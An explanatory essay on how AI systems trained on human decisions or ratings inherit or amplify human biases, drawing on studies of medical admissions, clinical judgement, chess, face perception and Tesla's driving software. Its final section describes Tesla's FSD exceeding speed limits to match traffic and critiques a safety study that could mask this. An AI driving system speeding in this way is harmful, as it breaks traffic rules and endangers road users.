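# AI systems that inherit the human faults they were meant to remove

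## How a system learns from people, and which human errors it keeps

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can keep the human faults they were meant to remove, because developers build many of them by fitting them to records of what people did or to people's verdicts on what the systems produced. Companies and public bodies now use AI for work that people used to do alone, such as driving, screening job applicants, removing abusive posts, ranking emergency patients and answering questions. A common argument for this change is that people speed, tire, play favourites and contradict one another, and that machines will not. Copying people removes some human errors almost completely and leaves others unchanged or makes them larger, and we can largely predict which.

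*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes an early case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to sift applications before interview. It was meant to save work and to end inconsistencies in how the admissions staff chose. Franglen studied their choices, wrote rules to match, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record.

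Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. According to the editorial, whose text the AI Incident Database reproduces, the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The program probably did achieve the consistency hoped for, because a fixed formula gives the same form the same score every time.

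### The promise and the training target

A deployment rationale is the reason an organisation gives for replacing or assisting people with a system. Here, the reason is that the system will lack a particular human fault, which at St George's was inconsistency. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, state the broadest version of this rationale, that AI "will rid decisions of bias", and argue that large language models have failed to do so.

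Whether a system removes the human faults it was meant to remove depends heavily on its training target, which is what the developer trains it to predict or produce. The target can be a human decision, a human preference or a later outcome.

Training on human decisions is called imitation learning. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it as an agent acquiring a policy, or a rule for what to do in each situation, by observing and imitating proficient agents, called experts. Real experts don't always perform well, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even perfect imitation of flawed demonstrations reproduces the flaws. The learner can also add faults of its own. A small mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstrator encountered, where it has no example to copy and makes further mistakes. Language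 models also start out this way, by learning to predict text that people wrote.

In preference training, raters compare outputs and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they choose. Raters judge the task without having to do it, so the faults the model learns from them are faults of judgement. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the raters themselves hold implicit biases, and that this training mostly teaches a model to give unbiased answers to direct questions. In their example, models that describe African Americans favourably when asked about them more often assign a speaker a low-status job or a conviction when the same content is in African American English instead of Standard American English.

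A developer can also train a system on later outcomes rather than people's judgments, for example on whether a new employee performed well or a patient deteriorated. The usual difficulty, called selective labels, is that outcomes exist only for the cases people selected, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Bias, noise and a worked example

Bias is error in the same direction each time, while noise is error that varies between judges or occasions and averages out. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* quotes Kahneman's formula for combining them, in which mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. He suspected that noise is often the larger part. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual difference was about 55%. Kahneman also observed that a simple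 rule removes noise almost perfectly.

Suppose a judge rates job candidates. Each rating is the candidate's true quality, minus 0.5 if the candidate belongs to group B, plus a random error with standard deviation 1:

rating = quality − 0.5 (group B only) + random error

For group B, the judge's bias squared is 0.25 and the noise squared is 1, so the mean squared error is 1.25. A developer fits a model to many thousands of these ratings, with inputs that reveal quality and group (a surname may be enough for the group). A model that minimises squared error learns the average rating for each kind of candidate. Averaging cancels the random errors but keeps the penalty, because it is in every group B rating. The model therefore rates each group B candidate 0.5 below their true quality, and its mean squared error for the group is 0.25.

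So the copy makes 80% less error than the judge on group B but is just as biased. The usual check, which compares a model's ratings with the judge's, would not expose this bias. By that measure, the biased copy has a mean squared error of 1 on group B, while a model that reported true quality would have an error of 1.25 and look worse. Franglen's 90–95% figure came from this kind of check.

The good half of this result also holds in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human games, using only games by players below a set rating. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500 when they always chose the most likely move. Weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move works as a majority vote that removes the blunders. The gain disappeared when the networks picked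 moves at random in proportion to the learned probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network that picks moves this way can never beat the best of the people it learned from. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 also did not surpass them, probably because stronger players' moves vary less.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of "diverse human biases and errors". The errors have to be diverse because a vote removes a bad habit that belongs to one player but keeps one that most players share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states formally that the method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Prejudice common to a whole selection panel clearly violates this condition.

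### How a copy can widen the gap

The judge and the copy can be equally biased in their ratings but not in their decisions. In this example, both accept anyone they rate above 0, and the candidates have three levels of true quality.

| True quality | Judge accepts, group A | Judge accepts, group B | Copy accepts, group A | Copy accepts, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 16% | none | none |
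| 0.3 | 62% | 42% | all | none |
| 1.0 | 84% | 69% | all | all |

At quality 0.3, the judge's average rating is 0.3 for group A and −0.2 for group B. Because the ratings vary randomly, the judge still accepts some group B candidates and rejects some from group A, and the acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points. The copy has no randomness, so it accepts every group A candidate at this quality and rejects every group B candidate, a gap of 100 points. The gap disappears for strong and weak candidates, because the half-point difference in rating doesn't change the copy's decision. If quality in both groups follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the judge accepts 50% of group A and 36% of group B overall, and the copy accepts 50% and 31%. The copy does somewhat more harm overall, all of it to group B candidates with quality between 0 and 0.5, whom it always rejects.

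The result is the same if the developer trains on accept-or-reject decisions instead of ratings. The model learns acceptance rates of 62% and 42%, picks the more likely decision, and again accepts everyone from one group and no one from the other. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) make the same argument about image labels in *Data Feedback Loops*. If a set of indistinguishable pictures of female health workers contains twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses. A model that samples labels at random in the learned proportions keeps the share of nurses at about two-thirds, but it also puts the noise back.

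How much a model exaggerates the majority depends on how much its inputs reveal. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) contains a proof that, for models whose probabilities match real frequencies, choosing the likeliest class inflates the majority most when the inputs carry no information and not at all when prediction is perfect. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) describe a case where 75% of examples belong to one class and the measurements barely separate the two. The best possible classifier then names the majority class almost every time, and any correction reduces accuracy. They also cite a model trained on pictures in which women did the cooking twice as often as men, whose predictions raised the ratio to five to one. Some amplification is avoidable, however. Leino and colleagues traced part of it to training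 that gives too much weight to many weak clues, and removing those clues reduced the bias without hurting accuracy.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which models amplified bias mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than what they had to predict. This condition fits selection work, because group membership can be inferred from a surname, while future performance is hard to predict.

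The effect can also compound if a model's decisions enter the next round of training data. New human labels limit this growth, even if those labels are flawed. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if one round of training adds at most a fixed amount of bias, and people label one new example for every nine the model labels, the total bias can never exceed ten times that amount.

### When a shared fault counts as inherited

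A system has inherited a fault from people if the fault appears in both the human data and the trained system, and if it changes in the system when the developer changes the data or the training target. The last condition is needed because a system could share a fault with people without having learned it from them.

The imaginary judge's penalty meets the third condition. If the developer keeps the same candidates but trains the model on their later performance instead of their ratings, the model learns true quality and the penalty disappears. At St George's, nobody is known to have refitted the program to a different panel's choices, so the evidence there is indirect. It is still strong, because Franglen took the rules from the staff's choices and kept altering them until they agreed with those choices.

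*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that changing what a model is trained to predict can reverse a bias as well as remove it. In a simplified example where the judge makes no random errors, an interview raises or lowers a candidate's score by one point, equally often. The judge sees the interview result, but the data omit it. The judge hires anyone who scores above 0, after subtracting a penalty from group B. Among candidates whose written record is worth 1.2, the judge hires everyone from group A, since even a bad interview leaves 0.2. From group B the judge hires only those who interviewed well, because the penalty takes 0.2 below 0. The group A hires average 1.2 and the group B hires 2.2, so a model trained on the performance of people hired rates group B a full point higher on identical written records. The paper proves more generally that the more the decision-maker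 discriminates against a group, the more the model favours that group. The model instead inherits the original bias if the developer trains it to predict the human decision itself, or counts everyone the decision-maker passed over as a failure. The proof also assumes that outcomes are recorded honestly, which would not be true of a prejudiced supervisor's appraisals.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence that a system learned a fault from people, because the fault can have another cause. Language models use information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle, and people recalling a list of words do much the same. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly each position in the input influences the final output in untrained networks with random weights, and found the same U-shaped curve. The networks' architecture produces this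 curve because early positions feed the output along many more paths than later ones, and a shortcut connection carries the last position straight through. Chowdhury measured influence rather than success at retrieval, and training may well add something, but human text cannot be the source of the basic curve, which exists before training.

Wrong answers pose the same problem of attribution. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) separates "imitative falsehoods", which a model produces because its training text makes them likely, from failures to learn. GPT-3, a language model of the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, an error that reflects no widespread human belief. Its largest version answered that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which is a common superstition. Larger models did worse on the paper's questions, as one would expect if models that imitate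 human text better also reproduce more of its misconceptions. To check whether awkward wording was the cause, Lin and colleagues tried questions with matching syntax but no misconception in them, and the larger models did better on those.

A more direct way to meet the third condition is to swap the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with two open language models. Each model was fine-tuned separately on its own data and on the other's. (Fine-tuning data are the examples of instructions and answers used after the initial training on text.) The study scored every version on 32 human-like cognitive biases and repeated the training with three random seeds. On a scale where 1 means perfectly tight groups, the versions scored 0.104 when grouped by original model and 0.028 when grouped by fine-tuning data. Both groupings are loose,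 but the pattern held in a second pair of models. This suggests that the biases mostly originate before fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether human text causes them, because the original models differed in architecture as well as in training text, and training one design from scratch on two bodies of text was too expensive to try.

Outsiders testing a commercial system usually cannot tell whether it learned an error from people. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) put 41,500 questions to Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for software to act on. Its developer trains those probabilities to match outcomes. Jev's chosen answers mostly avoided the classic human errors. Asked 2,000 times whether to invest in an unattractive project, it declined every time, whether or not the scenario included money already spent. Yet it suggested a sentence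 for a shoplifter that was 0.3 months longer after an irrelevant dice roll of 9 than after a roll of 3. The same rolls had produced a difference of about 2.5 months among human legal professionals, roughly eight times as much, in the same direction. Jev's error could come from human judgement in its training data or from how the model handles numbers, and researchers could find out which only by testing a version trained on different data.

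## Laboratory tests of copying a human judge

Researchers can give people cases with known answers, train a copy on their judgements, and compare its errors with theirs. The first tests used simple formulas. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgements could diagnose patients better than the clinician.

### Formulas fitted to clinicians

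Goldberg used test results from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics in the United States, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire from which Goldberg used 11 scores. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had already recruited 29 clinical psychologists to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using only those scores. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's ratings. The formula multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. Goldberg chose the weights to reproduce that clinician's ratings as closely as possible, without using the true diagnoses.

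Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The clinicians averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinician they copied. The advantage was small, but it persisted when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest. The formulas were then more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

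His explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead the same person to rate the same scores differently on different occasions, and a formula cannot do that. Goldberg took an equation from earlier research on judgement to work out when this advantage is large enough to matter. In plain words, it is:

clinician's accuracy = (agreement × ceiling × consistency) + extra insight

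formula's accuracy = agreement × ceiling

The ceiling, the accuracy of the best possible formula of this type, was 0.46. Agreement, the correlation between the clinician's formula and that best formula, averaged 0.68. Consistency, the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the clinician's own formula, averaged 0.77. Extra insight, accurate judgement that no weighted sum can express, added a little under 0.05. Copying gained about 0.07 in accuracy by making consistency perfect but lost the extra insight, which leaves the advantage of roughly 0.03.

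Copying a clinician's judgments does not bring the weights closer to the best ones. If the clinician gives one score too much weight, the formula does too. The average clinician's accuracy fell 0.18 short of the ceiling, and the copy recovered only about 0.03 of that. The other 0.15 was due to badly chosen weights.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, which provides a check on the explanation. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical clinician or formula, but still well below 0.46. A formula fitted to them scored 0.33, so copying slightly lowered the score this time. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so the formula could only lose insight. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what the information is worth, a simulation of them will reproduce those misconceptions.

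### What the judges' weights were worth

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed this work and similar studies. The usual explanation for why a formula modelled on a judge beats the judge was that it extracts the judge's underlying policy from behaviour that varies for irrelevant reasons. Dawes pointed out that beating the judge is weak evidence that the policy is good, because any fixed formula is perfectly consistent. A fairer test is whether the judge's weights beat random weights.

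He and Bernard Corrigan had run that test on five sets of data, with 10,000 random formulas for each. They chose each item's weight at random but kept its direction, so better test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every item equal weight. The table shows average correlations with the right answer.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
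|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The copied formulas beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights always did better. The judges evidently knew which items mattered and in which direction, but their opinions about how much each one mattered made the predictions less accurate, and the copies kept those opinions. None of these tasks involved race or sex, but if a judge penalized foreign surnames, a formula fitted to that judge's decisions would keep the penalty too.

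Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the formulas that copied them. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the refitted formulas beat their officers. The benefit of copying thus depends on choosing a formula that suits the data, although Libby's original result shows how small the benefit can be.

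### A network trained on judgements of faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) replaced the formula with a neural network and followed a bias from one group of people through the network to another group. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so each set had a right answer, and exactly half the sets were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, where the rate was 56.72%. In later blocks it fell to 51.87%.

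Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sad. The network classified 65.33% of the new sets as more sad. The same network trained on the true answers was 96% accurate and had a bias of only 1 percentage point, so the network's design did not cause the larger bias.

To find out why the lean had grown, they trained the network on two artificial sets of answers that both leaned towards "more sad" by 3 points, as the human answers did. When the answers were otherwise correct, the network's lean stayed at 3 points. When they were otherwise random, the network classified every set of faces as more sad. This is the exaggerated majority described earlier, at its strongest because random answers are unrelated to the faces. The human answers lay between these extremes, since they were right only 63% of the time.

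The network trained on human judgments was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people it copied, but it was about five times as biased, so a test of accuracy alone would have made it look like an improvement.

Glickman and Sharot also tried training people instead of a network. Another 50 participants looked at 100 sets of faces with the original group's answers, then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which did not differ reliably from the original group's 53%. The new participants probably had the same lean before they started, while the network had none, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

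### People who learn from the copy

In the last stage, 50 new participants first judged faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In 300 more trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused on the initial answers, which were "more sad" 56.3% of the time overall. That share rose from 50.72% in the first block to 61.44% in the last, as people started to make the network's error by themselves.

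Three control groups of 50 people separated the effect of the answers themselves from the effect of believing a machine gave them. Some participants saw answers from the people trained in the previous stage, and some were told the wrong source.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" over baseline | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
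| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both the source of an answer and its label made a difference, but the label had a much stronger effect on whether participants gave way in a disagreement. They gave way about as often to human answers labelled as AI as to the network's own answers. A system's errors therefore spread more easily when it has a reputation for being less fallible than people.

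A second experiment compared one-sided with scattered error. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and worked with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors in both directions. The last two had errors of the same average size. Only the one-sided algorithm biased people's own estimates, which were 2.66 points too high, compared with 0.62 before they worked with any algorithm. The correct algorithm made people more accurate. Participants believed the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the one-sided algorithm had, although the measured influence was equal.

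Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After looking at these images, participants were more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager. Such choices rose from 32.36% to 38.20%, compared with a change from 28.42% to 27.28% in a group that looked at abstract patterns. The experiment shows that the images affected people's choices, but not how much of the generator's skew came from human judgement.

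In the experiments with faces and dots, people worked with the algorithms until the end, so those results don't show whether the bias lasts once the algorithm is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether a patient had an invented disease. A pretend AI gave correct advice except on images with a 40/60 split of dark and light cells, where it was always wrong. The researchers built in this error, so the experiments test only how bias passes from machine to person.

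In an experiment with 199 people, those advised by the AI misjudged 35% of the 40/60 images, against 6% for those working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the group that had used it still misjudged 18% of these images, against 5% for the others. The group that had used the AI also leaned in its direction on evenly split images, which it had never advised on, so people had probably learned something more general than the answers for particular images.

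In a further experiment, 197 people each worked both with and without the AI. Those who began with it got 37% of the 40/60 images wrong while using it and 33% after it was removed. Starting alone did not protect people from the bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. Participants who started alone had an error rate of only 7%, which rose to 37% when they began using the AI. About 81% of participants noticed that the system made mistakes, but this was not enough to protect them either.

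Warnings make people somewhat less likely to adopt an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people picked up less of the error if told how often the AI was wrong than if told how often it was right, although the two statements carry the same information. A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the effect. Even so, people who were warned and had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without its help. The participants in all these studies were students or members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, and trained doctors might well resist an obvious error better.

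### Why shared errors survive averaging

Goldberg's formulas were only slightly better than the clinicians they copied. The chess networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on weak players' games surpassed those players by much more. The training data came from about a billion online games and included only the moves and results, not the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

Their improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used a strong chess program to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. When the network picked moves at random in the proportions it had learned, the average chance was 37.8%. Always playing the most likely move raised it to about 40%. The choice made little difference in most positions, but in some it raised the chance by more than 5 percentage points. This fits how weak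 players often lose, by playing reasonably and then blundering at a critical moment.

The gain depends on players blundering in different ways, as the arithmetic of voting shows. Suppose 101 people judge a case independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. In a type of case where a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A model that always gives the most likely answer does roughly what the majority would do, so it almost never makes the errors that only a minority would make, but it nearly always makes the errors that most people would make.

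Averages of numerical ratings follow a similar rule. If everyone's error consists of a shared part and an independent personal part, then:

squared error of the average = (shared part)² + (typical personal part)² ÷ number of judges

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the penalty against group B remained in the earlier rating example. It reduces a shared error only if the new judges err in other directions.

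Zhang and colleagues found signs of this limit in chess. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and the variety fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The better players are limited more by knowledge that all of them lack. They also make clear that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

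### Later work on outperforming the demonstrators

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested the voting effect on invented facts, which let the researchers control what each simulated expert knew. When every expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a language model trained on text from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. The paper acknowledges that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, and it describes two ways a model might still do better than its sources.

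One way a model can become more accurate than the people it learns from is if knowledgeable people write more about a subject than ignorant people do. Lawyers, for example, comment more on the law than others, so the correct answer can be the most common in the text even if most people would get it wrong. In the experiments, models trained on data from enough such specialists came close to perfect accuracy, even when each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This probably helps chatbots on technical questions. It does little for a system trained on a selection panel's scores, because every member scores applicants, including those who judge them poorly.

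A model can also combine facts that no single expert knew together. It answered 34% of such questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps and more than 60% when it wrote them out, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. But if the experts agree on a false fact, the model will reason from it.

Most other methods for outperforming a demonstrator use something besides the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* notes that an imitating agent is not generally meant to outperform its expert. According to *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), methods that aim to outperform the expert need a reward, meaning a score for good results, and a live environment to practise in. The chess networks are an exception because they improved by voting alone.

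*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) shows how much practice can add to imitation. Its learner imitated a demonstrator who scored about 1,900 points in the video game BeamRider, but also explored the game itself, and it reached about 11,500. When the researchers replaced half of the demonstrated moves with random ones, the learner still scored about 10,700. These mistakes were scattered, however, and the experiment did not include a demonstrator with a consistent bad habit.

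The same restriction applies to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), which studies why learners that get a teacher's feedback during their own attempts often do better than learners that copy a fixed record. Its explanation treats the teacher as an expert who makes occasional random mistakes. That fits a large language model teaching a smaller one reasonably well, but it fits a profession with a shared prejudice less well.

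Developers can also try to identify the better demonstrators and train mainly on their demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) trains a model to estimate each demonstrator's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. When true skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, with skill between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, and the model tended to treat bad demonstrations as good. A second stage of training corrected most of these mistakes.

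## Tesla's driving system and the speed limit

Many drivers speed, so a car trained to copy drivers would probably learn to speed too. Tesla sells such a car. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and city streets while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. FSD can also exceed the speed limit, and European governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to allow that.

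### The promise and the training method

Tesla supported its application for European approval with a dossier of safety studies, *Article 39*, which attributes part of FSD's safety to its capacity to "mitigate human error through consistent attention and predictable behavior". According to The Next Web (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in April 2026 that the coming version 15 would "far exceed human levels of safety" even without supervision, and he had described versions 12 and 14 in similar terms. Finland's transport agency accepts that the system could considerably reduce accidents caused by human factors (Traficom, 2026).

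A system that copies people can still be more attentive and predictable than they are, because lapses of attention are mostly random. Speeding is different because so many people do it. Depending on the European country, between 35% and 75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads, 9% to 63% on rural roads and 23% to 59% on motorways, according to conclusions from a 2020 seminar, published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023). The document also cites an estimate by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, that about 2,000 lives a year could be saved if average speeds across the EU fell by 1 km/h.

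In its dossier, Tesla describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists respect for traffic rules and signals among the properties that emerge from this learning, along with smoothness and keeping a safe distance. In Europe, some of the training data is what Tesla calls Golden Manual data, which trained operators record while driving by hand. By the time of the dossier, they had driven almost 2 million miles, about twice as far as Tesla's test drivers had driven there with FSD switched on.

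By the voting argument from the chess networks, a network that settles on typical behaviour should speed more often than people do where 75% of them speed, and less often where only 35% do. A driving network also receives information about the road and the surrounding cars, so whether it speeds depends on how many of its demonstrators sped in that situation. If Tesla's operators kept strictly to the limit, imitating them would teach the network to do the same.

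### Rolling stops

Tesla has already had to remove one common human habit from FSD, which is slowing down at a stop sign and rolling past it without stopping. In early 2022 Tesla recalled cars with a test version of FSD because the software could do this at some junctions when it detected no traffic or pedestrians nearby. The software had not picked up the habit through training, as Tesla's engineers had written it in deliberately. They disabled it with an update.

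Version 12 replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a network trained on video, so the system could now learn such a habit from the footage. When Musk broadcast a drive with it in August 2023, he said that no line of code made the car stop at stop signs. It had learned this from examples, and Tesla had to look for footage of complete stops because so few people make them. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published the following month, describes staff grading clips so that the network would learn from good drivers, with a top-rated Uber driver as the standard.

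Choosing good drivers removes a fault only if the people choosing count it as a fault. A driver can be smooth, alert and crash-free while doing 60 km/h in a 50 zone, and passengers may well give that driver five stars. According to Musk, Tesla solved the stop-sign problem by selecting clips that showed exactly the behaviour the regulator wanted. To fix speeding, it would have to do the same, either by leaving out clips in which the driver exceeds the limit or by marking them as bad examples.

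Tesla later tested FSD at stop signs in Europe, on fixed routes through six cities between June and November 2025. FSD passed a test if the safety driver did not need to take over, either for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. It passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 93%, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. Only one of the 24 kinds of test, staying out of bus lanes, had a lower pass rate. FSD did much better at yielding to people and vehicles:

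| Test | Number of tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 92.9% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Motorway exits | 861 | 94.1% |
| School zones | 652 | 99.5% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Yielding to trams | 1,181 | 100% |

People ignore stop signs and bus lanes more readily than they ignore a tram, so the pattern is roughly what imitation would produce. The evidence is weak, though, because the results don't separate rolling stops from other failures at stop signs, such as hesitating or not seeing the sign, and the poor result at motorway exits doesn't obviously match a human habit. The score also depends on when a safety driver thought they had to step in, so a car slightly over the limit in a school zone could still pass.

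### What sets the car's speed

FSD works out the speed limit from its cameras and map data. Whether it then exceeds that limit depends partly on the network and partly on controls that Tesla built around it. The controls differ between markets, as Claims Journal (2026) explains in a Reuters report:

| Control | Market | Who sets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Max Speed | Europe | Tesla's software | Adjusts the maximum speed to the flow of traffic |
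| Speed Offset | Europe | The driver | Allows the car to exceed the limit by a chosen margin |
| Five modes, from Sloth to Mad Max | United States | The driver, from Tesla's presets | Ranges from driving below the limit to exceeding it aggressively |

American drivers used to have an offset as well. A writer for Electrek complains that version 14 replaced it with the five modes, so he can no longer choose how far over the limit he is comfortable going. He thinks nobody wants a car that keeps to 50 while the traffic does 60. Customers like him give Tesla a commercial reason to let the car speed, regardless of what the network has learned.

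Until November 2026, European drivers could set the offset as high as 50%, allowing up to 75 km/h where the limit is 50. Traficom points out that the offset only sets a maximum. FSD keeps adapting its speed to the situation below that maximum, whereas ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver sets. On Finnish motorways, FSD could not exceed 120 km/h, the highest speed permitted there.

### Exemption request 5 and Study 8

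UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance in Europe, does not allow everything FSD does, so Tesla asked for five exemptions. The fifth would let the system raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Tesla's evidence for this exemption is Study 8, an analysis of 708 randomly selected moments from its own test drives in Europe.

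A sample was included only if the software had raised the car's maximum speed above the limit it had detected, the car was driving faster than that limit, and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of those vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one. It dropped samples in which the car or the median vehicle was moving at less than 25 km/h, which left 680.

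In 668 of the 680 cases (98%), the car was travelling at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest of them. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected speed limits "without introducing excessive speeding behaviour".

These results suggest that FSD drives with restraint. About half of any group of drivers travel above the group's median speed, while FSD did so in only 2% of cases. Some of this restraint is unavoidable, however, because a car following another in the same lane cannot go faster than it for long. When only one other vehicle is nearby, its speed is both the median and the maximum, so a car that matches it exceeds neither.

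The larger problem is that Tesla compared the car's speed with that of nearby drivers rather than with the speed limit. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, three nearby cars are doing 58, 60 and 64, and FSD is doing 59. It passes both comparisons at 9 km/h over the limit. If the other drivers all go 10 km/h faster and FSD does too, it passes again, now at 19 km/h over. The score stays the same however fast people drive, as long as the car keeps pace, so it measures how closely the car conforms to human speeding. A car that had inherited the fault completely could get a perfect score.

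Study 8 also can't show how often FSD speeds, because it included only samples above the detected limit. It required another vehicle nearby, which excludes empty roads, where a speeding car has no traffic to match. All the samples come from Tesla's test fleet and from cases where the software raised the maximum, so they don't show how customers would use a 50% offset.

Tesla's explanation could still be correct in many of these cases. If a road's real limit is 70 and the software reads it as 50, a car doing 60 with the traffic is not speeding. But neither comparison uses the posted limit, so the results cannot show whether the car was correcting for a misread limit or copying drivers who speed. The exemption's wording also covers limits that the car has detected correctly, so it goes further than Tesla's explanation.

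To test whether the system still had the human fault of speeding, researchers would record how much of each journey the car spent above the verified limit and how far above it went. They would do this on both empty and busy roads, and take the same measurements for people driving those roads.

### The European dispute

EU law lets manufacturers sell technology that conflicts with existing rules if they show that it is at least as safe as those rules require. One country's authority can grant provisional approval, which other countries may recognise while they wait for an EU-wide vote. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests and analysis, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026).

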